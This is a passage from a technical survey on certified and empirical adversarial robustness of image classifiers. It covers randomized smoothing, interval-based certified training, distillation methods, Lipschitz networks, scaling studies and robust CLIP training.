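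The base classifier has to recognise pictures under heavy noise. On ImageNet, noise with σ = 0.25 has a Euclidean length of about 97, nearly 200 times the radius of 0.5 that it is meant to secure. A network that has only seen clean photographs has no reason to do well on such pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noise of the same σ. Training with a different σ lowered the certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed to do more harm than too much. With a 50-layer ResNet as the base classifier, they certified these shares of 500 ImageNet test pictures:

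| ℓ2 radius (ImageNet) | σ | Standard accuracy of the vote | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A summary table in the paper lists σ = 0.50 for the radius of 2.0, but no certificate at that noise level can exceed a radius of 1.9. The first certified figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points because it comes from only 500 images.

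No other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet pictures at the time, but the certified radii are small. A change of length 1.0 could move 1,000 of a picture's roughly 150,000 numbers by 8 brightness steps each. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over all the numbers, moves each by a third of a step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

On CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 limits, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with networks trained by the method of Wong and colleagues. With the same small ResNet, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii, and with a 110-layer ResNet it did so at every radius. They attribute the small network's result to the filters that Wong and colleagues' method sets to zero. A smoothed classifier can use the full capacity of its base network because its training doesn't have to keep a bound small.

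The order seems to reverse under ℓ∞ limits. An ℓ∞ change of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 has a Euclidean length of at most 0.43. The best smoothed classifier certified 43% of the test pictures at a radius of 0.5, so it certifies at least that many here, and probably a few more. The ResNet of Wong and colleagues certified 53.9%. At 8/255, the Euclidean length can reach 1.74. Smoothing certified only 14% at a radius of 1.5, so it certifies at most that many at 1.74, while the ResNet certified 21.8% at 8/255. This conversion is conservative because the ℓ2 ball also contains many changes that an ℓ∞ attacker cannot make, but Gaussian smoothing cannot give a better certificate if only the class shares are known.

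Smoothing also moves much of the computation from training to use. Certifying one picture took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting without a certificate, using 100 noisy copies, took only 0.15 seconds on ImageNet and was right 65% of the time. It gave no answer for 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close, but this fell to 1% with 10,000 copies.

In separate work from 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues trained the base classifier on pictures altered to fool the smoothed classifier, with noise added. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), this gave the largest certified ℓ2 radii up to then. Adversarial training gives no guarantee by itself, but here it increased the radius that smoothing could certify. The overview also describes later work that chooses σ to maximise the radius, uses other noise distributions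 to certify regions of other shapes, or proves limits on what smoothing can achieve.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate holds for one perturbation set around one image. A proof for ε = 0.1 does not cover a change of 0.11, and training at 0.1 does not penalize errors caused by changes larger than 0.1. A proof for one norm also gives only a weak guarantee for another. An ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255 covers every ℓ2 change up to a length of 0.031, because no single pixel value can then change by more than that, but the typical ℓ2 limits on CIFAR-10 are several times larger. Converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius divides it by 55 on CIFAR-10 and by nearly 400 on ImageNet.

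Many real attacks fall in neither kind of ball. Besides rotations, Wong and Kolter mention specially made glasses that fooled a face-recognition system. An exact verifier can in principle handle any set of images bounded by flat surfaces, and Tjeng and colleagues give blurring-type filters as an example. Someone still has to define the set first, and the proof is only as relevant as that choice. A set can also be too large. Where the balls around images of two different digits overlap, as on MNIST at ε = 0.4, a certificate for one image guarantees the wrong answer for some perturbed versions of the other.

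Certified accuracy also depends on the labels in the test set. If a picture of a 7 is mislabeled as a 1, a network proven to output 7 throughout the ball is counted as wrong on that picture, while one proven to output 1 is counted as correct. A few such pictures would not change the outcome of a comparison like 54% against 22%. But they could decide a comparison like the one between the two small MNIST networks above, which depends on whether more than 17 of 300 undecided pictures have adversarial examples.

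Finally, the theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Networks usually run with about seven significant digits, and the order in which a graphics card adds up a long sum can change the last ones. The program that computes the bound also rounds, and solvers for mixed-integer programs accept solutions that violate a constraint by a tiny amount. These errors are too small to invalidate a proven margin of 0.5, but they may invalidate one of 0.0000001. They probably have a negligible effect on certified accuracy on a test set, because few pictures have margins that small. But an attacker can search for those few. To avoid wrongly certifying them, the verifier has to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and allow for rounding in the deployed network as well.

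## Training that combines attacks with proven bounds

On an ordinary network, Wong and Kolter's bound certifies many more pictures than plain intervals do, but researchers have usually found that intervals are better to train on. The most successful recent methods for ReLU networks therefore train with intervals, the loosest bound, and use attacks to make up for the looseness.

### Why looser bounds often train better networks

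Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five relaxations on a small convolutional network for MNIST. They scored the tightness of each relaxation by how many test pictures it could certify on an ordinarily trained network over a range of ε. Then they trained a new network with each relaxation at ε = 0.3 and certified it with the same relaxation:

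| Relaxation (MNIST, ε = 0.3) | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from above with the same line as Wong and Kolter, but picks the lower line separately for each unit. CROWN-IBP (R) finds the limits l and u with intervals and uses CROWN only for the final scores. hBox uses intervals for unstable units and treats the others exactly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals also gave the best result, 29.0% against 22.8% for Wong and Kolter's bound.

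hBox is provably at least as tight as intervals on every network, so on the best interval-trained network it would certify at least as many pictures as intervals do. If training always found the best possible weights, training with hBox could therefore not give a worse result than training with intervals. In the experiment it was 3 points worse, so the problem must lie in how gradient descent searches for the weights.

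Jovanović and colleagues trace the problem to two properties of the training loss, which a network with one adjustable weight w can illustrate. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is 1 + ReLU(x + w). For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest output is exactly 1. The relaxations give these lower limits:

```
intervals:                 1
Wong and Kolter's bound:   (1 + w²)/2
CROWN:                     1 if w ≤ 0,   w if w > 0
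```

CROWN's limit drops from 1 to 0 as w passes zero, because CROWN switches to a different lower line there. The gradient just before the drop doesn't reflect it, so a training step can cross the edge into a region from which gradient descent doesn't recover. hBox has similar jumps where a unit changes from unstable to always on.

Wong and Kolter's bound is continuous, but it curves because the slope u/(u − l) depends on the weights, and these fractions compound from layer to layer. When the first layer's weights move along a straight line, interval limits are piecewise linear, while Wong and Kolter's limits are ratios of polynomials whose degree can reach 60,000 in a network with two ReLU layers of 100 units. That degree is only an upper limit on the complexity, but even much simpler functions of this kind can have many local peaks. In one of the paper's examples, Wong and Kolter's bound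 was tighter than intervals everywhere along the search path, yet gradient descent got stuck and reached a worse value than it did with intervals.

Most of this evidence comes from comparing the properties of five relaxations with their results. In a more direct test, Jovanović and colleagues loosened the intervals by an amount that jumped up and down as the weights changed. The MNIST network reached a certified accuracy of 81.8% with few jumps, but averaged 57.0%, with large differences between runs, when there were a thousand times as many jumps and the tightness was roughly equal. They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but removing one defect often introduced another, and none of the repaired versions beat intervals.

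Training also affects how loose the intervals are. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) cites earlier work showing that interval training constrains the weights until the intervals are close to exact. The tightness scores in the table were measured on an ordinary network, so they are weak evidence of how loose the intervals are after interval training.

Training with tighter bounds produces better networks in some settings. In the attack tests of De Bartolomeis and colleagues, networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound did better than those trained with intervals at small ℓ∞ limits on CIFAR-10 and under ℓ2 limits. By 4/255 on CIFAR-10, they no longer led, scoring 39.1% against 41.5% for Fast IBP. On MNIST at an ℓ2 limit of 1.25, they scored 69.8%, compared with 27.6% for the best interval method.

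Those figures come from attacks, but ε has the same effect on certified accuracy under ℓ∞ limits. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, CROWN-IBP certified 57.1% of CIFAR-10 test pictures at 2/255, compared with 56.0% for intervals. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP certified 32.6% and intervals 35.3%. This is probably because a small ε leaves fewer of the unstable units that make the loss hard to minimise. Under ℓ2 limits, intervals probably do badly because they allow for every neuron reaching its extreme at once, which an attacker with a limited total change can rarely achieve.

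### Losses between the attack and the bound

Interval training greatly reduces standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues' interval-trained network classified 67.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 88.7% for their PGD-trained network. Researchers have since looked for training losses that lie between the loss under attack, which is too weak to make the network's robustness provable, and the interval bound, which constrains the network too much.

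COLT, which Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev published in 2020, applies the attack to the network's hidden layers. It computes a convex set that contains every value a hidden layer can take, using a relaxation equivalent to Wong and Kolter's. An attack then searches this set for the point that most raises the loss, and the remaining layers train on that point. COLT repeats this in stages through the network, freezing the earlier layers. The point may not correspond to any real picture, so the later layers learn to handle some of the unreachable values that a verifier's loose bounds will include.

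SABR (small adversarial bounding regions) instead shrinks the set of pictures to be bounded. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) first run PGD in the full ball. They then place a small box of half-width λε around the attacked picture, with λ between 0 and 1, and move it inwards wherever it would stick out of the ball. The loss is the interval bound over this box. For example, if ε = 8/255, λ = 0.1 and the attack brightens a pixel by the full 8/255, the box covers changes to that pixel between 6.4/255 and 8/255.

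At λ = 1 this is ordinary interval training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. Müller and colleagues found that most linear layers widen intervals by a factor of 10 to 100, so any reduction in the width of the input box matters. They also proved that if a ReLU's input is more often negative than positive, which is typical after certified training, the average width of its output grows more than proportionally with the width of its input, so a box a tenth as wide gives an output that is, on average, less than a tenth as wide.

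*TAPS* (2023), by Yuhao Mao, Mark Niklas Müller and two colleagues, divides the network in two. It uses intervals to pass the full ball through the first layers, which gives a box of possible values at a hidden layer. PGD then searches that box for the values that produce the worst output from the remaining layers. The intervals make the box too large, which overestimates the worst case, but the attack may miss the worst point in the box, which underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. Unlike COLT, TAPS trains both parts together, which required a way to pass gradients from the point the attack finds back through the limits of the box. It also runs a separate attack for every class, which makes it slow on datasets with many classes. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box.

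MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and co-authors published in 2024, is a weighted average of the two losses:

```
L = (1 − α) · L_PGD  +  α · L_IBP
```

L_PGD is the loss on the attacked picture, and L_IBP is the interval bound on the loss over the whole ball. De Palma and his co-authors call a loss expressive if changing one setting moves it continuously from L_PGD to L_IBP. SABR's loss is expressive, with λ as the setting. The related loss CC-IBP averages the margins instead of the losses and then computes the cross-entropy. Exp-IBP, the main loss that De Palma and his co-authors tuned to resist attacks, is also expressive, but it multiplies the two losses instead of averaging them.

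### Why a certificate is still valid

None of these training losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. The small network from the explanation of Wong and Kolter's method shows how the guarantee fails. With c = 1, its margin is 1 − ReLU(x + 0.2) + 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5), and the attacker may choose any x from −1 to 1. The true worst case is a margin of 0.3 at x = 0.5, where the loss is 0.554. The training losses depend on where the attack stops:

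| The attack stops at | Margin there | SABR's lowest margin (λ = 0.05) | MTL-IBP loss (α = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5, the worst case | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.557 |
| x = 1, where FGSM stops | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.375 |

If the attack finds the worst case, both methods slightly overestimate how bad it is, as a valid bound should. If the attack stops at x = 1 instead, SABR's small box covers only x from 0.9 to 1, and its limit of 0.6 is twice the true worst margin. The MTL-IBP loss is also well below the true worst-case loss.

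After training, the verifier calculates certificates from the finished weights and the full perturbation ball. Its proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so a misleading training loss can result in a network with few certificates but not in a false certificate. In the small network, the verifier can split the second ReLU into an "off" case, with x up to 0.5, and an "on" case, with x from 0.5. The lowest margin is 0.3 in both cases, so the network is provably robust even if the training loss was wrong.

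This separation lets the newer methods use a much stronger bound for certification than for training. Melis and colleagues first check that the network classifies the unaltered picture correctly, then run AutoAttack. If the attack fails, they try interval bounds, two forms of CROWN and finally branch and bound. They allow 1,000 seconds per picture and count it as uncertified if time runs out, so certified accuracy depends partly on the time limit. For one CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, verification took about three days, roughly ten times as long as training.

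### What equal tuning did to the reported gains

Papers on these methods usually copied the results of older methods from earlier papers, although training schedules, verifiers and time limits differed. Mao and colleagues put the main methods into one code library, CTBENCH, with the same seven-layer convolutional network and the same verifier. They tuned each method's settings, corrected errors in how published code handled batch normalisation, and strengthened a penalty on the weights to reduce overfitting. In the table, "best combined" is the best result among SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP, and the lead is its distance from IBP in percentage points:

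| Dataset and ε | IBP certified, published | IBP certified, retuned | Best combined, published | Best combined, retuned | Lead, published | Lead, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95% | 98.26% | 98.39% | 98.52% | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.80% | 93.62% | 93.95% | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 55.99% | 63.24% | 64.41% | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.28% | 35.44% | 35.41% | 0.47 | 0.13 |
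| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 19.82% | 26.09% | 27.73% | 8.22 | 7.91 |

The lead shrank in every row, but most of it remains on photographs at small ε. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it is only 0.13 percentage points. When Melis and colleagues trained MTL-IBP three times in this setting, its certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so a lead this small could easily be due to variation between training runs. MTL-IBP still has a real advantage there in standard accuracy, with 54.3% against 48.5% for IBP.

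The weight of the interval term may explain why ε matters so much. Mao and colleagues found that at small ε, the networks that training constrained least had the most certificates. At large ε this relation broke down, and reducing the constraint could lower the number of certificates. Combining intervals with an attack mainly relaxes the constraint, so it can help most at small ε.

The six certified methods in the benchmark also failed to certify many of the same pictures. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, all six failed on the same 452 of the 10,000 test pictures. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been almost zero. The researchers suggest that some pictures are intrinsically hard to certify, which would limit how much further changes to the loss could help.

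CTBENCH also includes adversarial training, and whether certified training does better under attack again depends on the adversarial training baseline. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD training for 240 epochs reached 35.9%, slightly below SABR's 36.1%. Melis and colleagues trained the same network on PGD images for only 30 epochs and reached 42.6%. Robust overfitting probably explains much of this difference. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, TAPS reached 94.7%, ahead of PGD training at 93.8% but behind EDAC, a newer form of adversarial training, at 95.0%.

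### Learning from an attack-trained teacher

The two newest methods use knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same design. The student is meant to learn the teacher's accuracy, while an interval term in the training loss keeps the student's robustness provable.

AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues published in June 2026, replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP's formula with a comparison between the two networks:

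```
(1 − α) · KL( p_teacher(x) ‖ p_student(x + δ) )  +  α · L_IBP
```

The attack chooses δ to fool the student. The first term then asks the student to give the attacked picture the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one. Ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a larger margin, without limit. A teacher that gives "frog" a probability of 0.8 and "cat" 0.1 instead sets a finite target, a margin of log 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with the interval term. They used α = 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. Their results for photographs were:

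| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | After AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
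| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

"About 0%" means that the verifier certified none of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. This is weak evidence, because ten failures in a row would happen about 6% of the time even if a quarter of all pictures were certifiable. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports better evidence from similar teachers, tested on 500 pictures with up to 600 seconds per picture. The verifier certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and none at 8/255, but 17.4% on Tiny ImageNet. About 0% is therefore credible for CIFAR-10 but doubtful for Tiny ImageNet.

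De Palma introduced the other distillation method, CC-DIST, in February 2026. Its student imitates the teacher's features (the numbers that enter the last layer) instead of the teacher's class probabilities. The method adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for the squared distance between the teacher's features on the unaltered picture and a mixture of the student's features on the attacked picture and their interval limits. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4% and standard accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%. At 8/255 it raised standard accuracy by one point and left certified accuracy about the same.

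Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT's certified accuracy is up to 5.4 points higher than CC-DIST's. The largest gap is on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where they trained CC-DIST themselves with AD-CERT's settings and teacher and certified only 59.8% of the pictures. De Palma's published CC-DIST network has 64.6%, about half a point below AD-CERT, and its standard accuracy is 2.3 points higher than AD-CERT's. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-DIST could narrow the gap.

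### Networks that limit change by design

All the methods so far train an ordinary ReLU network so that its robustness can be proven. A 1-Lipschitz network is instead built so that its scores cannot change faster than its input. In the ℓ∞ version, changing every pixel by at most ε changes each score by at most ε. One suitable building block stores a number for each of its inputs and outputs the largest difference between an input and its stored number. If no input changes by more than ε, neither does the output, and the same holds for any number of stacked layers.

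The true class can then lose at most ε and a rival can gain at most ε, so any margin above 2ε is a certificate. At 8/255, a margin of 0.063 is enough. Checking this takes one pass through the network, with no relaxation and no branch and bound. The drawback is that such networks are hard to train, because a unit that outputs only its largest difference passes a gradient to a single input. SortNet, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, is the best-performing network of this type in De Palma's account. Melis and colleagues compare it with the other methods, and the table gives certified accuracy with standard accuracy in brackets:

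| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 55.99% (67.49%) | 35.28% (48.51%) | 19.82% (26.77%) |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 64.41% (78.82%) | 35.41% (54.28%) | 27.73% (35.97%) |
| CC-DIST | 64.60% (81.55%) | 35.52% (55.13%) | 27.88% (43.78%) |
| AD-CERT | 65.08% (79.21%) | 35.84% (53.69%) | 28.19% (40.06%) |
| SortNet | 56.94% (67.72%) | 40.39% (54.84%) | 18.18% (25.69%) |

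AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy for a ReLU network in all three settings, by less than half a point in each. SortNet is 8 to 10 points behind it at the two smaller limits but 4.6 points ahead at 8/255. SortNet's 40.39% may not be the highest figure at 8/255, because De Palma notes that training on extra, artificially generated pictures improves 1-Lipschitz networks further. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-DIST reached 14.1% certified accuracy at 1/255 and 28.6% standard accuracy.

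### Where the teacher's accuracy goes

An AD-CERT student has lower standard accuracy than its teacher and usually resists AutoAttack less well. The student's imperfect imitation of the teacher explains very little of this. When Melis and colleagues removed the interval term on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student had 88.6% standard accuracy and 73.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the teacher. Adding the interval term lowered these figures to 79.2% and 68.4%. At 8/255, with another teacher, it lowered standard accuracy from 77.1% to 53.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.6% to 36.5%. Training for provability thus lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about 5 points at both limits, and lowered standard accuracy much more at 8/255 than at 2/255.

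The student needs to be trained on attacked pictures to withstand attacks. Students trained to imitate the teacher only on unaltered pictures had slightly higher standard accuracy than the teacher, but their accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.7% at 2/255 and 0.5% at 8/255.

Better verifiers could certify few additional pictures for the students at 8/255, where only 0.85% of the test pictures survived AutoAttack without a certificate. At 2/255 the share was 3.3%. Almost none of the teachers' robustness has been proven. The teacher at 2/255 is more robust than its student if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for fewer than 4.0% of the test pictures, and less robust if it missed them for more than 7.3%. An error that large seems unlikely at such a small ε, so the teacher is probably more robust, but no one can currently prove it.

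SortNet's results at 8/255 are a reason to attribute part of the loss to ReLU networks and interval bounds rather than to the requirement of a proof. Its standard accuracy is higher than the AD-CERT student's, and its certified accuracy is only 1.6 points below the teacher's accuracy under attack. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this ε and proposes trying distillation on Lipschitz networks. SortNet's standard accuracy is still almost 19 points below the teacher's, so neither approach has yet produced a provably robust network that classifies unaltered images nearly as well as an adversarially trained one.

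## Other kinds of image change, larger models and costs

### Changes measured by another norm

A network trained under one limit is also partly protected under others. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained very large ImageNet classifiers, called AdvXL, on ℓ∞ changes only. They then ran AutoAttack under ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits too, where an ℓ1 limit bounds the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values. The other networks in the table also trained only on ℓ∞ changes:

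| Network (ImageNet) | Standard accuracy | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.0% | 55.8% | 44.7% | 21.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 75.2% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same, tested on larger pictures | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL (ViT-g/14) | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

An ℓ2 limit of 2 lets an attacker turn four of a picture's numbers from black to white, and an ℓ1 limit of 75 allows 75 such changes. These networks were trained only on changes of up to four brightness steps. AdvXL is nearly as robust under the ℓ2 limit as under the ℓ∞ limit, but its accuracy is 24 points lower under the ℓ1 limit.

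Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that small changes to the architecture improve robustness to unseen norms more than to the norm used in training. The most important change, ConvStem, replaces the coarse first step that cuts a picture into patches with several small convolutions. In the two ConvNeXt-B rows, the difference is 0.5 points under ℓ∞ and 4.7 under ℓ2. The ConvStem network also started from pre-trained weights, so the stem may not account for the whole difference.

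The size of the test picture also affects the results. The two ConvNeXt-L rows show one network tested at 224 and 336 pixels per side. Enlarging a picture 1.5 times multiplies the ℓ2 size of the same visible change by about 1.5 and its ℓ1 size by 2.25. The limits stayed at 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1, so the attacker could make only smaller visible changes to the larger pictures. This probably explains much of the 9-point gain under ℓ2. AdvXL's last training stage also used 336-pixel pictures, so the second ConvNeXt-L row is the fairer comparison. AdvXL leads it by 11.6 to 14.2 points across the three norms.

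### Several norms at once, and sets learned from pictures

Kolter and Wong tried two ways of widening the perturbation set. In one, with Pratyush Maini, they trained against the union of an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 ball. A simple method is to run one attack per ball and train on whichever result has the highest loss. Their method instead runs a single attack that, at every step, computes one candidate move for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. On CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03 (ℓ∞), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 12 (ℓ1), the classifier still labelled 47.0% of test pictures correctly under the attacks in all three norms, compared with 40.6% for earlier approaches.

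A union of balls still excludes most blur, fog and changes of lighting. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (2021), Wong and Kolter therefore learned the set from pairs of pictures, one original and one altered. They trained a generator g that takes a picture x and a short list of numbers z and returns an altered picture. The perturbation set contains everything the generator can produce from a small z:

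```
S(x) = all pictures g(x, z) with ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε
```

An attacker now searches over the generator's input z instead of over pixels, so PGD training works almost unchanged. Randomised smoothing also works if one adds the noise to z, but the resulting certificate covers only images the generator can produce. Wong and Kolter learned perturbation sets for common corruptions of CIFAR-10 pictures and for photographs of the same scene under different lighting, and trained networks with both empirical and certified robustness to these changes.

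### Corruptions and unforeseen changes

On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues found that mild noise training and PGD training had almost the same average accuracy but did well on different corruptions. Mao and colleagues tested certified training on MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions to MNIST digits. They compared ordinary, adversarial and certified training at ε = 0.1 and 0.3, dividing each network's accuracy on corrupted digits by its accuracy on clean ones.

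They report that certified training beat ordinary training on every corruption except brightness, where both robust methods failed. But they also say that certified training can help or hurt a lot, depending on the corruption. When it hurt, adversarial training usually did no better than ordinary training. Certified training did better than adversarial training on pictures reduced to their edges, and worse on pictures with a stripe. The networks with the highest certified accuracy were not noticeably better on corruptions, and ε made little difference.

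Mao and colleagues did not include noise training, Ford and colleagues did not include certified training, and the two studies used different networks, so their results cannot be combined into one ranking of the three methods. An average would also depend heavily on the choice of corruptions, because the effect of each method varies so much from one corruption to another.

Training a classifier on one kind of visible change can make it more resistant to similar changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet pictures, half of them covered with translucent geometric patterns. The networks became more resistant to patterns with new shapes, but not to patterns in new colours. Six people who classified pictures with one of these patterns were right more than 93% of the time, even at the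 highest opacity.

The same study ran such attacks, along with corruptions and changes of artistic style, on 36 mostly ordinary vision models. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of about 3 points in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a drop of about 13 points. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these two simple fits do not separate the effects. Attacks on the best model, DINOv2-G, succeeded 10.3% of the time. None of these attacks used the model's gradients, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would withstand PGD.

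### The highest accuracies under attack

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results that also records lower figures when a more specialised attack finds more errors. In April 2026, its leading network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% standard accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented this network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). A modified version called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification. The network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th, with 44.04% robust accuracy.

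In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher figure in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their vision transformer has 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% standard accuracy, but was not on the leaderboard. On CIFAR-100 they reached 44.07%, compared with 42.67% for the RobustBench leader. For ImageNet at 4/255, AdvXL's 71.0% appears to be the highest published result.

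All of these networks use adversarial training. The only CIFAR-10 entry marked as verifiably robust on the leaderboard, a five-layer network, ranked 92nd. Its accuracy was 32.64% under AutoAttack, and its proven accuracy was 32.24%.

The CIFAR-10 records depend on generated training pictures. Wu and colleagues varied the share of such pictures while training a smaller transformer for 1,000 epochs, with 50 million generated pictures to draw on:

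| Share of generated pictures (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | Standard accuracy | After 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

A network trained only on generated images was almost 17 points more robust than one trained only on real photographs. The generator was trained on CIFAR-10, so the gain does not come from new photographs. Robust overfitting probably explains part of the difference, because Wu and colleagues kept the final weights instead of stopping early.

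Generated data helps small networks too. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer ResNet on PGD images without extra data and got 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their addition to the network raised this to 47.3%. RobustBench lists a network of similar size, trained with 100 million generated images, at 58.5%.

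### Why more scale may stop helping on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this can go. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated pictures, using TRADES with a ten-step attack, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses:

```
L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E
```

N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E is the loss that remains at any scale. B and E depend on how closely the generated pictures match real ones. The formula also predicted the losses for two generators that were not used to fit it.

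According to the formula, when the images are good, extra computation is best used to increase the network size N and the amount of data D at about the same rate. The formula also implies that the previous record-holder was too large for its amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, using the same amount of computation. It reached 71.59%, about one percentage point more than the larger network.

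The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the paper's best network needed. The paper estimates that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, and the result is best read as a forecast for this training method, since a better one could change the formula's constants.

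To see what might cause the plateau, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled the best network. They judged 727 invalid, meaning the picture no longer clearly shows its labelled class. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. If people classified all the other attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

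The match is suggestive, but the study was small and the three people worked on the project. They were about 25 points more accurate on the unaltered versions of those 2,629 pictures, but still got more than a tenth of them wrong. The attack accounts for only about two thirds of their errors on the altered versions. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, so most of its errors are on valid pictures.

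Yang and colleagues had found that the balls around CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes do not overlap at this ε. The invalid pictures do not contradict this, because a ball can contain a picture that people would assign to another class even if no such picture is in the dataset.

### Larger datasets and vision-language models

AdvXL needed a form of adversarial training that takes less computation because its dataset, DataComp-1B, has more than a billion web images. Wang and colleagues did most of the training on shrunken images with an attack of one or two steps, then trained briefly on full-size images with three steps. In a test on a smaller network, halving the images' width and height cut first-stage computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points.

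More data helped the larger networks most. With ImageNet alone, a ViT-H was slightly less robust than the smaller ViT-L (54.8% against 55.0% accuracy after 20-step PGD). With DataComp-1B and a much longer training schedule, the ViT-H reached 68.2%, and Wang and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau. DataComp-1B's web images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each attacked image to its caption, using a text encoder from CLIP.

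CLIP is a widely used pair of networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give matching pictures and captions similar lists of numbers. Many chatbots that accept pictures use this kind of image encoder, so an attack on the encoder can mislead the whole system. Most early attempts to protect CLIP briefly fine-tuned an existing encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that this greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. It instead trains CLIP from the start on pictures altered to make the model pair them with the wrong captions.

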